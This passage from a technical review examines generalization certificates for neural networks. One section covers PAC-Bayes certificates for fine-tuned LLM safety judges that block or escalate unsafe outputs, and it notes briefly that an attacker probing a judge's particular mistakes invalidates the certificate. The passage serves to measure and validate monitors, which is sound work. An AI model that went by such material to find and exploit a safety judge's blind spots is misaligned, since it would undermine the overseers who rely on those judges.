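For two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate to imitate the target in classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogate learned from the labelled reviews and from the target's predictions on the unlabelled ones. Because the surrogate depends on the unlabelled data, the bound has to count the surrogate's description length twice, once for its risk and once for its disagreement with the target.

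They measured error with the Huber loss, a smooth loss that here cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but its certificate was 0.152, close to the maximum. GPT-2's surrogate imitated it less closely and had a test loss of 0.035.

The disagreement term by itself also bounds how much accuracy a model could lose when a developer rounds its weights to make it cheaper to run. For both language models, Bazinet and colleagues found a version with four-bit weights that, according to the bound, errs at most about 2 percentage points more often than the original. Computing this bound requires no labels and no certificate for either model.

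### What agreement with a surrogate explains

The disagreement bound depends on f only through its predictions, so a lookup table would get the same certificate as a network that learned a general rule if the two had the same outputs. Any explanation of why f generalizes therefore has to come from the surrogate.

A good surrogate could connect compressed networks to ordinary ones, which earlier compression bounds did not do. If a network with a short description agreed with an ordinary one on nearly every image, the ordinary network would be computing almost the same simple rule. But the compressed surrogates in these experiments started from networks already trained on 20 percent of MNIST's training set or half of CIFAR-10's. Their compressed updates take up only 30 to 40 bytes, and on CIFAR-10 they barely improved the pretrained network, if at all. The certificate is therefore close to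 a held-out test, as with other learned priors.

A data-free surrogate would not yet work on CIFAR-10. The compressed network of Lotfi and colleagues has a certificate of 58.2 percent. If it errs on about a third of new images, as it did on its training images, it must disagree with the ResNet-18 on at least a quarter of them. Adding that disagreement to the certificate would give an error bound above 80 percent for the ResNet-18.

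Pick-to-Learn comes closer to an explanation, at least on MNIST. It builds a small training set by repeatedly adding examples that the current network handles badly. The examples it never picks can then serve as a test set, with a penalty because the others were chosen after looking at the data. The surrogate's bound can't be lower than the share of examples picked, so a total of 3.9 percent means that fewer than 4 percent of the training images determine the surrogate. The deployed network therefore behaves almost like one that needed only those images. On CIFAR-10, where the certificate is 57.1 percent, the same argument explains very little.

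### Certifying a judge of language-model outputs

Another solution is to deploy the compressed model itself. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, from November 2026, does this for safety judges, which are language models that decide whether a user's prompt or another model's response is safe. Developers use them to block or escalate outputs when there are too many for people to check.

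The study starts from five existing judges in the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Each judge is fine-tuned on a benchmark that has its own definition of "unsafe". The certificate bounds how often the judge's verdict differs from the benchmark's label on new prompt–response pairs. A separate certificate bounds the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the label (0 or 1).

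As in the earlier transfer-learning bounds, the description length covers only the change made by fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds a small trainable update, called an adaptor, to each weight matrix. Even these adaptors take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe on the largest benchmark, which makes the bound vacuous.

The study's own version, LoRA-GT, trains only one to four numbers per layer, which control fixed directions of change in that layer's weights. It rounds these numbers to a few bits and stores a single scale factor for the whole model. For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits and the scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. A separate scale for each layer would raise the total to 576 bits.

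The table gives the range over the five judges, at 95 percent confidence. The same labelled examples serve for fine-tuning and for the certificate.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
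| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within about two points of the test error. On Egida they are around twice the test error or more, though still informative for a sample of 792.

The Brier certificates are weaker on small samples. All five Egida certificates are between 0.31 and 0.34, above the 0.25 that a judge would score by always answering "50 percent". On BeaverTails, the certificates are between 0.13 and 0.16.

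The certificate applies to the exact judge that a developer would run, but that judge is less accurate than a standard one. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA's. Most of this increase came from training so few parameters, and little came from rounding them.

### How much the choice of bound matters

With δ = 0.05 and

B = ( KL + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n,

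the generalized Catoni bound is

R ≤ the smallest value, over all c > 0, of ( 1 − exp(−c·r − B) ) / ( 1 − exp(−c) ).

This inequality holds for every c at once, whereas Catoni's original bound holds for a fixed temperature, so choosing the best c afterwards adds no penalty to the bound. With the best c, the inequality is identical to the kl bound with the same confidence term, so its advantage over earlier work on language models comes from replacing looser formulas.

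Suppose a judge errs on 15 percent of the 792 Egida examples and its adaptor takes 100 bits to describe, including overheads. The KL term is then 69 nats and B is about 0.096. The generalized Catoni bound is 34 percent, McAllester's form gives 37 percent, and the quadratic bound from PAC-Bayes with Backprop gives 44 percent. The quadratic bound is the loosest because the values here are above 25 percent. On average over the study's experiments, the quadratic and lambda bounds were looser than the tightest bound by about 0.069, a much larger gap than for McAllester's form.

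These differences are small compared with the effect of the adaptor, which took the certificate on BeaverTails from vacuous to about 17 percent for the best judges. Sample size also matters, since with 300,567 examples the same 100 bits would add less than one percentage point to the error rate.

### A held-out test for the same judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* presents scarce labelled data as the main reason to avoid a held-out test, but its comparison only partly supports this. The PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter when the test set was very small, by up to 0.27 on Egida. Held-out bounds were tighter once about 10 percent of the data was held out on Egida (only 79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1 percent on Aegis.

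A held-out test can also certify the more accurate standard adaptors. The best of them misclassified 17 of the 196 further labelled Egida pairs that the study used for testing. After a correction for picking the best of six settings on those pairs, the binomial upper bound on their error rate is about 15 percent. The best PAC-Bayes certificate on Egida is 36 percent, for a judge with a higher test error.

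The certificate shows that very few bits are enough to adapt an existing judge to a new definition of "unsafe". It does not explain how the judge acquired the abilities that make such a small change sufficient. The study also emphasizes that shorter adaptors have tighter certificates, but this is mostly because description length is part of the formula. In all 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, standard LoRA had the longest description and the worst certificate, but the lowest test error rate.

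### Certificates from representations

*Escaping Parameter Space* (October 2026) obtains the 12.4 percent certificate for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by analysing the network's representation, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer computes for each image. It uses no prior, posterior or description length. If images of the same class have similar representations, a very simple classifier can label a new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours.

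The method divides the training data into five parts and trains five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each extra network, it adds upper limits on three rates:

- **Error:** how often the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels images in the omitted part.
- **Agreement:** how often that classifier and the extra network give different labels on those images.
- **Stability:** how often the extra network and the deployed one, trained on all the data, differ on a separate set of unlabelled images.

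As in *Bound to Disagree*, the sum is an upper bound on the deployed network's error. For the ResNet-50, whose test error was 4.3 percent, the nearest-neighbour error contributed 5.7 percent, disagreement with the classifier 1.8 percent and instability 1.2 percent. These add up to 8.7 percent, so they presumably leave out most of the margins for finite samples. On CIFAR-100 the certificate was 44.6 percent, against a test error of 19.4 percent.

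The nearest-neighbour classifier makes the bound looser and is useful only for diagnosis. The extra network was trained without the omitted images, so its errors on them would give an ordinary held-out bound, no higher than the sum of the error and agreement terms. Adding the stability term to that bound would certify the deployed network.

It does work as a diagnosis. When networks are trained on partly wrong labels, their test error can rise and then fall again as width increases. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that varied width, the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily, and only the disagreement term peaked, near the width at which networks could just fit the training data. This suggests that the representation kept improving while the final layer temporarily used it poorly.

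Another experiment suggests why bounds on noisy weights tend to be loose. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 67 percent, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on its representation still reached 84 percent. A PAC-Bayes posterior has to keep the noise low enough for the final layer, which is sensitive to it.

The study also tests for a cause by training six-layer networks on house numbers with an added penalty that pushes representations of the same class apart. With all four activation functions tried, training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour error rose. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the property themselves. However, the penalty may have changed other things too, and the nearest-neighbour error is itself an error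 on new images, so it would be expected to rise with the network's test error. How SGD comes to group images by class remains an open question.

### A bound that ignores the network

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* reports MNIST certificates of 8.8 to 9.4 percent for six networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. These would be better than the 11.6 percent from data-free compression, but the proof has a serious gap.

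The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random probability distributions, and it is placed over data sources instead of weights. Training a network on a data source drawn from this prior gives a random network, which defines a prior over weights. The posterior over weights is defined in the same way, after the distribution over data sources is updated on the training sample. The classifier is therefore still randomized, so the certificate would not cover a single deployed network even if the proof were complete.

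Training can only lose information about the data source, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over weights is at most the divergence between the two distributions over data sources. This step is correct if training is a fixed, deterministic function of the data source, as the paper assumes. But the final bound divides the space of labelled examples into cells and uses a divergence computed from the number of training examples in each cell. Grouping examples into cells also loses information, so this divergence can be far smaller than the one the proof requires. Using it instead is valid if training depends on the data only through the cell counts, but networks are not trained on images that way.

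The theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell that contains everything, and in that case the divergence is zero. For 60,000 examples, the guarantee would then be the training error plus about 0.9 percentage points, for any network and any labels. A network that had memorized random MNIST labels would get a certified error of about 1 percent, although it errs on 90 percent of new examples.

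The theorem is therefore false as stated, and its MNIST figures should not be compared with valid certificates. The penalty also fails as an explanation because it depends only on the data and the chosen cells. It is the same for every architecture and does not reflect what the network learned.

### Data from a different source

All these guarantees assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the examples used for the certificate. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the users' prompts, the model that answers them, its system prompt and its sampling settings. The BeaverTails certificates apply to responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The Egida certificates apply to a mixture of ten models, not to any one of them alone. The certified distribution may contain attempts to trick the model, as Egida's does, but an attacker who looks for the judge's particular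 mistakes changes the distribution.

According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, changing the model requires a new certificate, which takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. But if the judge did not learn from that sample, an ordinary held-out test on it would give a valid and tighter certificate.

*Escaping Parameter Space* says its method extends to distribution shift because it also gives certificates on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the ImageNet classes. But these certificates use labelled ImageNet-V2 images. For the best pretrained network, the nearest-neighbour certificate was 23.1 percent on ImageNet and 43.0 percent on ImageNet-V2, and the second figure could not have been derived from the first.

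Unlabelled data from the new source can show whether a deployed network and its surrogate still agree, but not whether both are making the same new mistakes.

An old certificate remains useful only if one can bound how much has changed. Suppose at least 90 percent of future cases still follow the certified distribution and nothing is known about the rest. A judge certified to err on at most 16.9 percent of cases could then err on up to 0.9 × 16.9 + 10, or about 25 percent, of all cases. The 90 percent figure must come from knowing how people will use the system, since the original sample contains no information about it.
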